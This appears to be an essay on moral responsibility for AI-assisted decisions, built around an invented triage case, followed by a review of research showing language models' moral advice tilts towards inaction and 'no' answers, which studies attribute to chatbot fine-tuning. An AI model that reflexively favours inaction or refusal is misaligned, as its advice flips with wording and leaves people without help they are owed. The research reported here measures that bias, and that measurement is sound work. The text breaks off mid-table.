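# Human and machine moral reasoning, and who answers for AI-assisted decisions

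## Moral judgement, machine advice and the kinds of responsibility

Hospitals, insurers, courts, banks and public offices use AI-assisted decision-making, in which software informs a decision that a person or an organisation then makes in its own name. Many of these decisions are moral ones, because somebody stands to lose something important and could reasonably complain of unfair treatment. This raises the questions of how a machine's moral reasoning differs from a person's judgement, and who has to answer when a person relied on the machine and the decision went wrong. The answers are connected, since nobody can fairly blame a person for missing a fault that she had no way to recognise.

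In an invented case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Mrs Adler is 71 and has pneumonia; Mr Brandt is 58 and has sepsis after an operation. A scoring system, software that predicts a number or category for a case, estimates that with the bed Mrs Adler would have a 64 per cent chance of survival and Mr Brandt 66 per cent. The triage committee, three clinicians with twenty minutes to spare, pastes both files into a language model, software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and asks who should have the bed. The model recommends Mr Brandt and gives a paragraph of reasons, including that Mrs Adler depends on a wheelchair and so has little physical reserve. The committee agrees. Mrs Adler dies on the ward two days later. When her daughter asks why, a nurse looks up the note behind the remark about the wheelchair and finds that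 Mrs Adler had used one for six weeks, four years earlier, after breaking an ankle.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

The committee's vote, the model's paragraph, the managers who bought the software, the shortage of beds and the pneumonia all contributed causally to this death. A causal contribution does not by itself establish blame, since the pneumonia contributed and cannot be blamed.

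A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame her for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces much of the modern discussion to P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will people show one another. On his view, a person can be excused from blame, for instance because she caused an injury through an accident she did not foresee. She can also be exempt, as small children are, because nobody can reasonably demand better of her.

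Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that AI systems cannot be blamed. He argues that they have neither free will nor awareness, so it makes no sense to demand that they act voluntarily or knowingly, and responsibility stays with the people who develop and use them. Not everybody shares this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to hold artificial agents accountable without calling them responsible, roughly as people do with dogs, and to modify or delete those that behave badly. Deborah Johnson objects that treating the machine as a moral agent draws attention away from the humans who built and deployed it. Her objection looks right in the hospital case. Deleting the model might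 protect the next patient, but Mrs Adler's daughter would still want to know why three clinicians agreed with it.

The daughter is asking for answerability, which means that the committee owes those affected the reasons for its decision and must be able to give them. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020) treats "to be answerable for something" as the minimal meaning of the word responsibility. For Coeckelbergh, someone who follows a machine's recommendation and cannot explain why fails in two ways, because she does not know what she is doing and cannot give the people affected the explanation they may rightfully ask for. A printout of the model's paragraph would not be enough, because the daughter wants the committee's reasons, and the paragraph helps only to the extent that the committee can defend it. The committee owes her that explanation even if nobody is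 blameworthy.

Accountability is an arrangement under which a named party must explain a decision and face consequences for it. A hospital might require in advance, for example, that the committee's chair sign every triage decision and defend it before the medical director. (Some philosophers, including Gary Watson, use "accountability" to mean holding people to moral demands and blaming them when they fall short, which is closer to moral responsibility as defined above.) Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, with or without moral fault, so the hospital might owe the family money even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work from the 1990s is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it important to distinguish accountability from liability. The search for a liable party tends to end once somebody has been found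 to pay, leaving others without consequences, whereas accountability can apply to everyone who contributed to the outcome.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge, and that the two together are sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that the action must originate in the agent and that the agent must not act in ignorance. They apply differently to the committee, to the hospital as deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its decisions) and to the developer that built the model.

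On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control depends on whether the process that led to a person's act responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. It does not depend on whether she could have brought about a different result. Suppose the three committee members would have approved whichever name the model printed. Then nothing in the two files affected the vote, and in this sense the committee had little control, however free each member was to vote. That may only move the blame back to when the members fell into the habit of approving.

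The hospital had no say in the choice between these two patients, but it decided which software to buy, how long the committee got, and whether somebody had to open the original notes. The developer controlled training and testing, the warnings it gave to customers, and how the model responds to a request to choose between patients. The extent of the developer's responsibility is less clear. Kirsten Martin argues that a company that sells a system into a particular context takes on responsibility for the ethical implications there, because it knows the design and was in a position to shape it. Her argument fits a product sold for triage much better than a general-purpose model that a doctor opened in a browser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the harder case of whether makers of mobile phones should have anticipated their use in roadside bombs.

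In the standard discussion, knowledge covers what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and (more controversially) the alternatives. The agent has to be aware of her act under the right description. Each committee member knew that her vote gave the bed to Mr Brandt, but none knew that the same vote turned Mrs Adler away partly because of an ankle that had healed years before. They may also have overlooked the alternatives. The model was asked which of two patients should have the bed and named one, and nobody thought of ringing the hospital across town.

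Ignorance excuses, unless the person is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves someone culpably ignorant a "benighting act", and failing to open the wheelchair note looks like one. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the committee would be to blame for that failure only if it could be traced to something a member did in full awareness that it was wrong. Tired clinicians who never thought about the note would not be blameworthy. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking, and many of them ask instead what the person could and should have realised. This looser test is also the workable one for anyone judging a decision afterwards, because records seldom show what someone was thinking, whereas a log can show that nobody opened a note that was one click away.

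A machine's design can contribute to its operator's ignorance. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she missed the one that mattered. Her inattention contributed to the harm, but so did software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

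The hospital could bear some responsibility without knowing about Mrs Adler's ankle, if it knew, or could have learned from a trial on old files, that the model sometimes treats an old entry as current. The developer's responsibility depends largely on how specific foresight has to be. Some philosophers, including Zimmerman, require a belief that an event of exactly this kind could result, while others require only a general belief that someone might come to harm. On the strict view, hardly any developer would ever be responsible for a death on a ward. On the general view, a developer whose own tests had turned up misread notes could well be responsible, at least if it also knew that hospitals used the model this way, even if it could not explain this particular error. Coeckelbergh points out that even the developers of a machine learning system, who know in general how it works, generally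 cannot say how it arrived at a particular output.

Sometimes everyone involved has too little control or too little knowledge to be held responsible. Writers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

### Four roles for the machine

How much control and knowledge the committee has depends on the job it gives the machine. Engineers have graded such jobs for decades. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels in 1978, running from human control to full automation. Critics later refined the scale: Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished types of automation as well as levels, so that software might do all of the information gathering,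 some of the analysis and none of the choosing. Shneiderman himself rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control, and gives the example of surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely. For working out who answers, four roles are enough:

- Supplying facts: the model lists each patient's conditions with the date of every entry, and stops there.
- Recommending: the model names Mr Brandt, and nothing happens until the committee votes.
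- Deciding unless a person objects: the system assigns the bed after twenty minutes if no member has stopped it.
- Deciding alone: the system assigns the bed, and the staff find out when the porter arrives.

Supplying facts and making recommendations both count as decision support, meaning machine output that informs a decision a person still makes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes support from other arrangements by whether a decision is made if the human does nothing. If none is made, the person is a "gate", and if one is, she is only a "switch", who can redirect the process but isn't needed to run it. The paper leaves open how to judge morally someone who watches closely and deliberately lets the machine's choice stand. She seems hard to excuse, because she knew what was about to happen and could have prevented it, and people can be responsible for the results of their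 omissions.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) contrasts descriptive or predictive output, which helps clinicians understand a problem, with prescriptive decisions that people merely monitor. Recommendations are hard to place in either category. "Admit Mr Brandt" is prescriptive in content, even though the committee still has to vote on it. Whether the vote amounts to more than monitoring depends on what the committee does in its twenty minutes.

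So the formal role and the actual role can differ. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, which keeps a person informed, from a control loop, which also lets the person steer the system. A committee may formally have a vote but in practice only be kept informed. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people assign to language models, warns that some roles could accidentally turn into autonomous decision-making, for example through automation bias, the tendency to follow machine output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

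In an older case, from 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they believed its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains deferred to Aegis even though it had no formal authority over them and belonged to another ship.

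Organisations can drift the same way even when no individual defers. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that as governments automated student loans, benefits and speeding fines, decisions moved from the officials who dealt with citizens to the managers and computer experts who turned the rules into code. The official at the counter may still deliver the decision but have little power to change it. *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, 2020) describes how a system's design can leave moral control in human hands, diminish it, or prevent it.

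A long run of agreement between model and committee is weak evidence to an outsider of which role the model had in the hospital, since a good model and a careful committee would also agree most of the time. A better test is whether anything in the files could have led the committee to vote the other way. If nothing could, the committee's vote was a formality and the model was making the decision.

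### A number and a paragraph

The two systems in the example also give quite different material to the reviewer, the person who receives the output and formally makes or approves the decision. The scoring system produced 64 and 66, so the committee can see that it still has to decide the moral question of whether two points matter and whether anything besides survival does. But a score can reveal little about how it was calculated. Judges in several American states used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

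The language model produced a verdict with reasons in ordinary words. This is an advantage, because anyone could check the false claim about the wheelchair. But the model's paragraph also looked like a finished version of the letter that the committee would later owe Mrs Adler's daughter, and a tired member could adopt it as her own reasoning without having weighed anything. A fluent reason also does not show that the stated consideration played any part in producing the verdict. One has to know how such a system arrives at a moral answer, and how far that process resembles a person's, to judge whether it did.

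## How a person and a machine come to a moral judgement

### The human side

Psychologists disagree about how much of a moral judgement is reasoning. Some of the capacity for moral judgement appears early. Elliot Turiel and others found that preschool children think hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that breaking classroom etiquette is wrong only because there is a rule. Family, school, religion and profession later supply much of the content of people's moral judgements. An intensive-care doctor voting on a triage committee draws on what her parents taught her about fairness and what she learned as a junior doctor about which patients survive.

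Emotion also affects moral judgement. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one man instead of five, but most refuse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley, although the numbers are the same. Dilemmas like the footbridge one produced more activity in brain regions that earlier work had linked to emotion. On Greene's dual-process account, a quick emotional reaction leads people to reject the push, while slower deliberation favours saving the greater number. In support of this account, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found in 2007 that six patients with damage to a region involved in emotion were unusually willing to approve of acts like the push.

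Several researchers have challenged this account. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed Greene's response times in 2009 and found that a few poorly constructed dilemmas had produced the pattern that seemed to show deliberation overriding emotion. Guy Kahane and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who readily sacrifice one to save five in these stories show no special concern for the greater good elsewhere, so their answers may come more from a weak aversion to harming people than from careful counting. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, doubts that the stories reveal much about real life, since they don't show what someone would actually do or how they would live with it afterwards.

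Jonathan Haidt went further than Greene and argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He and his colleagues had told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many students called it wrong, gave up their reasons one by one as the interviewer rebutted them, and still called it wrong. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the act was harmless, so they had a reason all along. Haidt also allows that other people's arguments can change someone's intuitions. This is one reason to have three clinicians on a committee, though it helps only if they argue with one another.

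So a doctor, like a language model, may explain her decision with reasons that didn't produce it, which she put together afterwards. But the doctor has something at stake. Indurkhya describes the school siege at Beslan in 2004, where the hostage-takers let some mothers leave with one infant each, and many had to leave an older child behind. He thinks decisions like this usually scar people for life. Hospitals protect their staff from some of this with triage rules, because a nurse who follows an accepted procedure need not agonise over every patient she passes by.

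Having something at stake can make people judge worse. A doctor may favour the patient whose family is more likely to complain. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. A machine with no interests of its own would be free of this bias, though it might have picked up others from its makers.

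### Rules, scores and text

The oldest way to have a machine reach a verdict is to write its rules by hand. Experts agree on which facts count, a programmer turns them into conditions, and the software checks each case against those conditions in a fixed order. Lee Goldman's procedure for chest pain, for example, uses an electrocardiogram and checks for unstable angina, fluid in the lungs, and systolic blood pressure below 100. The moral judgement is made before any patient arrives, when somebody decides how many missed heart attacks are tolerable in order to treat everybody else more quickly.

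In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) calls choosing such rules an original decision and applying them a derivative one. In her example, a nurse follows the hospital's guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible. That seems right unless something about the woman should have made the nurse doubt the guidelines.

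Rules also miss cases that their writers didn't foresee. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who tells a machine never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the next unforeseen case will need another. An advantage of rules is that anyone who can read them can find the bad ones. If the hospital's software had contained a line that lowered a patient's priority because they used a wheelchair, an auditor could have removed it.

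To build a scoring system, a developer chooses a target to predict, collects old cases with known outcomes, and fits a formula whose weights best reproduce those outcomes. The formula gives each new patient a score, and somebody sets a threshold above which the score triggers an action. The choice of target and the choice of threshold each contain a moral rule, even though nobody writes one explicitly.

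In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that American hospitals were selecting patients for extra care with a score trained on a bad target. Its developer had trained it to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the score ranked Black patients as less needy. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

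A little algebra shows the value judgement behind the threshold. Let *p* be the estimated chance that a patient has the condition, *M* the harm of missing a true case and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Raising the alarm does less expected harm than staying silent when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A threshold of 20 per cent therefore makes sense only if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that whoever set the threshold chose, perhaps without noticing.

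Another problem with the survival score in the hospital case is that it estimated the patients' chances with the bed, 64 per cent for Mrs Adler and 66 per cent for Mr Brandt, but not their chances without it. Suppose those were 20 per cent for her and 45 per cent for him. The bed would then add 44 percentage points to her chances and only 21 to his, and anyone who wanted to save the most lives should have given it to her. Sonja Starr, whose work on sentencing Indurkhya discusses, makes the same complaint about risk scores in court. A judge choosing between one year in prison and two needs to know how the extra year would change the defendant's behaviour, and a high risk score doesn't show that. Starr also points out that the score is an average over people who share the defendant's characteristics, and that one defendant's behaviour is much less certain than the average.

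Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text, including court judgments, sermons, medical textbooks and quarrels on internet forums. To predict this text well, the model has to pick up how people argue about need, age and what someone deserves. People then compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, and adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that made the method well known, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. Some developers also use written principles. In a method that Anthropic published the same year, the model uses a principle to critique and rewrite its own answers, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then does part of the human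 raters' job by picking which of two answers fits a principle better.

A finished model generates its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. This procedure produced both the verdict for Mr Brandt and the reasons for it. Many recent models first generate a long stretch of working, which the user may or may not see. We can only guess how the wheelchair got into the answer. Medical writing often connects loss of mobility with frailty, and a model could follow that connection without taking account of the date on the note. Raters who preferred confident answers may have made matters worse, since a hesitant answer might have prompted somebody to recheck the file. Separate tests are needed to establish whether such a model has only moral performance, meaning that it gives acceptable answers, or also moral competence, meaning that it gives them because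 of the morally relevant considerations.

Indurkhya argues that no system trained on past data can learn that an accepted practice is wrong. Until 1992, Australian courts held that the country had belonged to nobody before the settlers came. The High Court rejected that doctrine in the Mabo case, but a program trained on the earlier judgments would have kept applying it. His argument works well against a scoring system but is weaker against language models, whose training text contains the Mabo judgment and two centuries of writing against slavery. These models can repeat the conclusions of past moral reformers and perhaps extend them to new cases. It is much harder to say whether they could start a reform that nobody had yet argued for.

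### What separates the two

Both people and machines get their first values from others. Véliz thinks the difference is that a person can later reconsider the purpose she is working for and a machine can't. Her example is the software that American for-profit colleges use to find customers by looking for people in poor districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. An employee who ran this campaign might come to find it shameful and resign. A current language model might well refuse to help with the campaign, so her description is partly out of date. But the model would refuse because its developer trained it to, and the developer could train it to comply instead.

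Nothing seems to matter to the machine. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms feel. Some language models produce sentences about their feelings, but this is poor evidence that they have any, since they learned from text in which people describe theirs.

Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons; they can only program it differently. That no longer fits language models, which often change their answers when a user objects. If a committee member had typed that the ankle had healed years ago, the model might have switched its recommendation to Mrs Adler. But the correction would usually affect only that conversation, and the next hospital would encounter the same fault. A doctor who learned what her vote had done would probably read old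 notes differently for the rest of her career. She could also visit the daughter, apologise and give evidence to an inquiry. A model can write an apology, but it has nothing of its own to give up and no later conduct it could promise to change.

The last difference is scale. If forty hospitals each run 500 files a year through the same model, and one file in 200 contains an old entry that the model treats as current, the fault affects about 100 patients a year, all of whom once had a temporary disability. Individual doctors also misread files, but their errors tend to affect different patients for different reasons. Shared training and shared prejudice can also lead many doctors to make the same error. A developer that finds the model's fault can correct it everywhere at once, but nobody can do that with a habit of mind shared by many doctors.

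### Can a machine be responsible?

It is tempting to conclude from all this that a machine cannot be morally responsible, but most of these differences don't support that conclusion. The number of patients whom a fault affects tells us how much harm it does and leaves open who is to blame. Borrowed values can't settle the matter either, or nobody with parents would be responsible for anything. The serious argument concerns feeling, and it goes roughly as follows:

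1. Only something that can act on moral reasons can be morally responsible.
2. To act on moral reasons one must understand why they matter, and only something that can feel understands this.
3. Machines cannot feel.
4. So machines cannot be morally responsible.

Much of its appeal comes from the way people respond to injury. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) observes that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it much more in the second case. He calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. We suspend these attitudes towards someone who is exempt from blame, such as a small child, and take what he calls the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson writes of a person we regard wholly in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot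 quarrel with him".

Strawson was writing about people, but the objective attitude describes quite well how a hospital would deal with a faulty model: it would restrict the model, have the developer retrain it, or stop using it. Alrawashdeh applies Strawson's account to computers. She thinks it can be appropriate to resent a person who punches her but not a cat that bites her, and that computers are like the cat in this respect. On her view, a computer can harm a patient but cannot *wrong* the patient, any more than a heart attack can violate the patient's right to life. People do sometimes shout at their computers, but this is consistent with Strawson's account, which concerns whether the attitude is appropriate. For that, there must be some will, good or ill, for the attitude to respond to.

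Strawson also notes that we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults, for instance "as an aid to policy". A hospital inquiry often does this when it treats the committee's mistake as a fault in the system and looks for ways to prevent another. That may be a good way to run an inquiry, but it does not make the three clinicians exempt from blame in the way small children are.

Véliz defends the whole argument. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. It might also get off someone's foot when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain and has no idea what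 she is complaining about. Véliz thinks algorithms are like moral zombies, although they copy much less of human behaviour. At most, their "values" are items on a list with numbers attached. On her view, a moral agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind.

She supports the second premise with the example of psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can talk fluently about moral arguments, but feel no remorse and, she argues, cannot appreciate morality. The evidence is less clear than she needs. Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway. If they are exempt from moral responsibility, the cause may be their many failures of rational self-control.

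Véliz also shares Deborah Johnson's practical worry that blaming the machine draws attention away from the people behind it, and thinks those people would then take less care next time. She adds that locking up a robot would be only for show (Robert Sparrow had made a similar point about punishing autonomous weapons). Daniel Tigard notes that bringing in artificial moral agents may seem only to push the problem back. These are good reasons to be wary of blaming machines, but they do not show that the second premise is true, because a machine could be a moral agent even if treating it as one were very inconvenient.

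The dispute also affects James Moor's well-known classification of ethical agents into four kinds. An ethical impact agent has ethical consequences, whatever its design, and the survival score is one. An implicit ethical agent has built-in ethical safeguards, as a triage program would if it blocked any use of disability records. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for itself. A full ethical agent, such as a member of the committee, can do this too and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The language model's paragraph about the two patients looks like the work of an explicit agent. Véliz thinks that only full agents are explicit ones, because she reserves the term "explicit" for agents that act *from* ethics, not merely in accordance with it, and she thinks acting from ethics requires feeling. Someone who used the term for any system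 that can represent moral considerations and draw conclusions from them could count the language model as explicit without supposing that it cares about anyone.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that some machines should be called moral agents even though they have no minds. Floridi and Sanders define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. To a doctor, a model that answers only when asked and never learns from the exchange seems to fail the second and third conditions. An engineer who includes the developer's regular retraining in her description might say that it passes the third. Floridi and Sanders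 then define morality as a threshold on observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

This is a useful way to write a specification. A hospital could, for instance, require that no recommendation rest on an entry more than a year out of date, and check the model against that rule. "Evil" is a strange word for a model that fails such a check once, and Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders can accept that today's machines are not responsible, because they separate moral agency from responsibility, which they think requires the right intentional states. They reject only the assumption that every moral agent must be responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether an agent that rewrites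 its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Such autonomy doesn't seem to remove the designer's responsibility, since the designer chose to release a program that could rewrite itself.

Semler disputes the second premise on functionalist grounds. Functionalists hold that what matters about a state is what it does, such as how it connects information to action, and not how it feels. Semler imagines a team that gives a robot every capacity they can except consciousness. The robot could still have beliefs and aims, and it could know a great deal about pain, including that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. It could count an injury to a bystander as a reason against taking the quicker way home, and choose differently if the bystander were not there. It could also follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it in its own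 words and apply it to a similar case. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks moral understanding requires these three abilities, among others. Semler doesn't see what feeling would add that responsibility requires. People know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what its pain is like.

Véliz can answer that these people have all felt *something*, and that this minimum lets them understand the octopus. Semler accepts that her examples don't rule this out and that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She also doesn't expect to convince people who hold theories of responsibility centred on felt emotion, such as Strawson's. So I would not call the second premise refuted, but it is too doubtful to support the whole case against machine responsibility. Semler's case is stronger for responding to reasons than for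 understanding them, because one can describe responding entirely in terms of what an agent takes into account and how its choices change.

Semler does not claim that any present system is a moral agent, but her conditions, unlike consciousness, suggest checks that one could make in the hospital. For example, one could change nothing in the file except the date on the wheelchair note and see whether the recommendation changes.

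Even if the model passed every such test and deserved some blame, the committee would not necessarily deserve less. When a consultant gives careless advice and a surgeon follows it without opening the patient's notes, both can be fully to blame.

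## Checking whether a machine's moral verdicts hold steady

Anyone who relies on a model's moral verdict assumes that the verdict depends on the case. If rewording the question or reordering the options would reverse the verdict, it gives no reason to choose one option over another, however good the explanation sounds. An organisation can check for this by describing the same case in several ways and comparing the answers, without settling any moral question or looking inside the model. A model that fails is not much use as an adviser on that kind of case, though passing doesn't show that its verdicts are right, since they may be consistently wrong.

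### One case, described twice

Suppose a housing office asks a language model for advice on doubtful claims. Mr Costa has missed an appointment, and the office suspects, without proof, that he has moved in with his sister. In one description, his payments will stop on Friday unless an official renews them, and the question is whether she should renew them. In the other, the payments will continue unless she stops them, and the question is whether she should stop them. The evidence and the possible outcomes are the same in both. If the model answers "no" both times, its advice would end Mr Costa's payments under the first description and continue them under the second, because both times it has recommended that the official do nothing.

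This is omission bias, a preference for inaction that persists even when the description is reversed so that inaction brings the opposite outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, sort the answers to such pairs into three rates:

- The omission bias rate is the share of pairs with "no" to both questions.
- The action bias rate is the share with "yes" to both, so that the model always advises stepping in.
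- The frame-consistent rate is the share with one "yes" and one "no", which means that the model wanted the same outcome each time.

The three rates add up to one. If the housing office tries 20 pairs and gets six "no/no", one "yes/yes" and 13 consistent, the rates are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65.

Twenty pairs are too few, though. Lee and colleagues report a Wilson interval with each omission bias rate, which gives the range of true rates that fit the observed one. For an observed rate *p* in *n* pairs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval extends equally far on both sides of a centre:

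centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 20, the centre is 0.33 and the half-width 0.19, so the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. The office can't tell whether the model sticks to the default in one case out of seven or in half of them. With 200 pairs and the same rate, the interval would run from 0.24 to 0.37. Both intervals assume the pairs are roughly a random sample of the office's cases, which they won't be if one person made them all up.

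A model that answered by flipping a coin would say "no" twice in a quarter of the pairs and "yes" twice in another quarter, and would look consistent in the remaining half. The office's 0.65 is not clearly better than chance, because its interval (0.43 to 0.82) includes 0.50.

A "no/no" answer isn't always a mistake. An official might think it worse to take away money a family has come to rely on than to decline to start paying it, in which case changing the default changes the case itself. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. The office can avoid most of this problem by writing pairs in which the default is accidental, for instance because two computer systems treat an expired form differently.

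### People, models and the pull towards "no"

People show omission bias too, so it matters whether models show more of it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the two in four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

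A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and a new one. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reversed the question. A third, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between a question and its reverse, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. It also reports that in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required them to act and 99.25 per cent of the time when it required no action.

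A pull towards "no" can look like omission bias. In both questions about Mr Costa, "no" means leaving things alone, so a model that tended to say "no" would get a high omission bias rate even if it had no preference for inaction. The pairs that Lee and colleagues use have the same weakness. The housing office could separate the two by also asking, about each description, "Should the official let the payments lapse?", where "yes" means leaving things alone. A model that favours inaction will answer "yes" to this question, while one that favours the word "no" will still answer "no". This doubles the number of questions, but each one adds little expense.

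In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. According to Dolan, the version that Meta had trained only to predict text did not show them, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version adjusted for use as a chatbot showed both strongly. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from this adjustment. Perhaps the raters who compare answers during training tend to reward caution, since advice to hold back rarely looks reckless. But the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the adjustment is responsible.

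If they are right, a developer can't rely on users' approval to detect the fault. "No, don't stop his payments" sounds humane and "no, don't renew them without evidence" sounds prudent, so a rater who sees only one of these answers has no reason to object.

### A larger set of pairs

Thirteen moral dilemmas are also too few to compare one model with another. Lee and colleagues started with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from an earlier collection and had a language model rewrite them as pairs. One pair concerns a badly injured deer on a forest road. In one version, a friend waits for your word before putting it down, and in the other, he will do it unless you stop him. Another model answered every pair in five roles, each following a different moral theory. The utilitarian had to choose whatever produced the most well-being overall, and the Kantian had to ask whether everyone could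 act on the same rule. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs in which at least one role consistently chose one outcome and at least one other consistently chose the opposite.

Eight models judged these pairs without being given any roles and had to answer "yes" or "no". The omission bias rate ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from the same company. Gemma was consistent in only 44 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower omission bias rate than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 0.491 in the smaller model and 0.110 in the larger.

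Gemini's low omission bias figure is partly misleading, because its action bias rate, 0.227, was the highest of the eight models. A buyer who looked only at omission bias would choose Gemini over the larger Llama model, although Gemini was consistent in 71 per cent of pairs and Llama in 84 per cent.

None of the eight models was among the strongest of 2026, and some dated from 2024. Lee and colleagues also tested five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, and found rates between 0.060 and 0.252. The fault seems to be smaller in better models, but all of them still showed it. The rates also depend on the choice of cases. The first eight models averaged 0.30 on the selected pairs and about 0.17 on a random draw from the whole collection, so the 0.30 figure should not be read as an estimate of how often a model would go wrong in the housing office's ordinary work.

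A deployer might hope to cure the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried four instructions, with these average results across the eight models:

| Instruction to the model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
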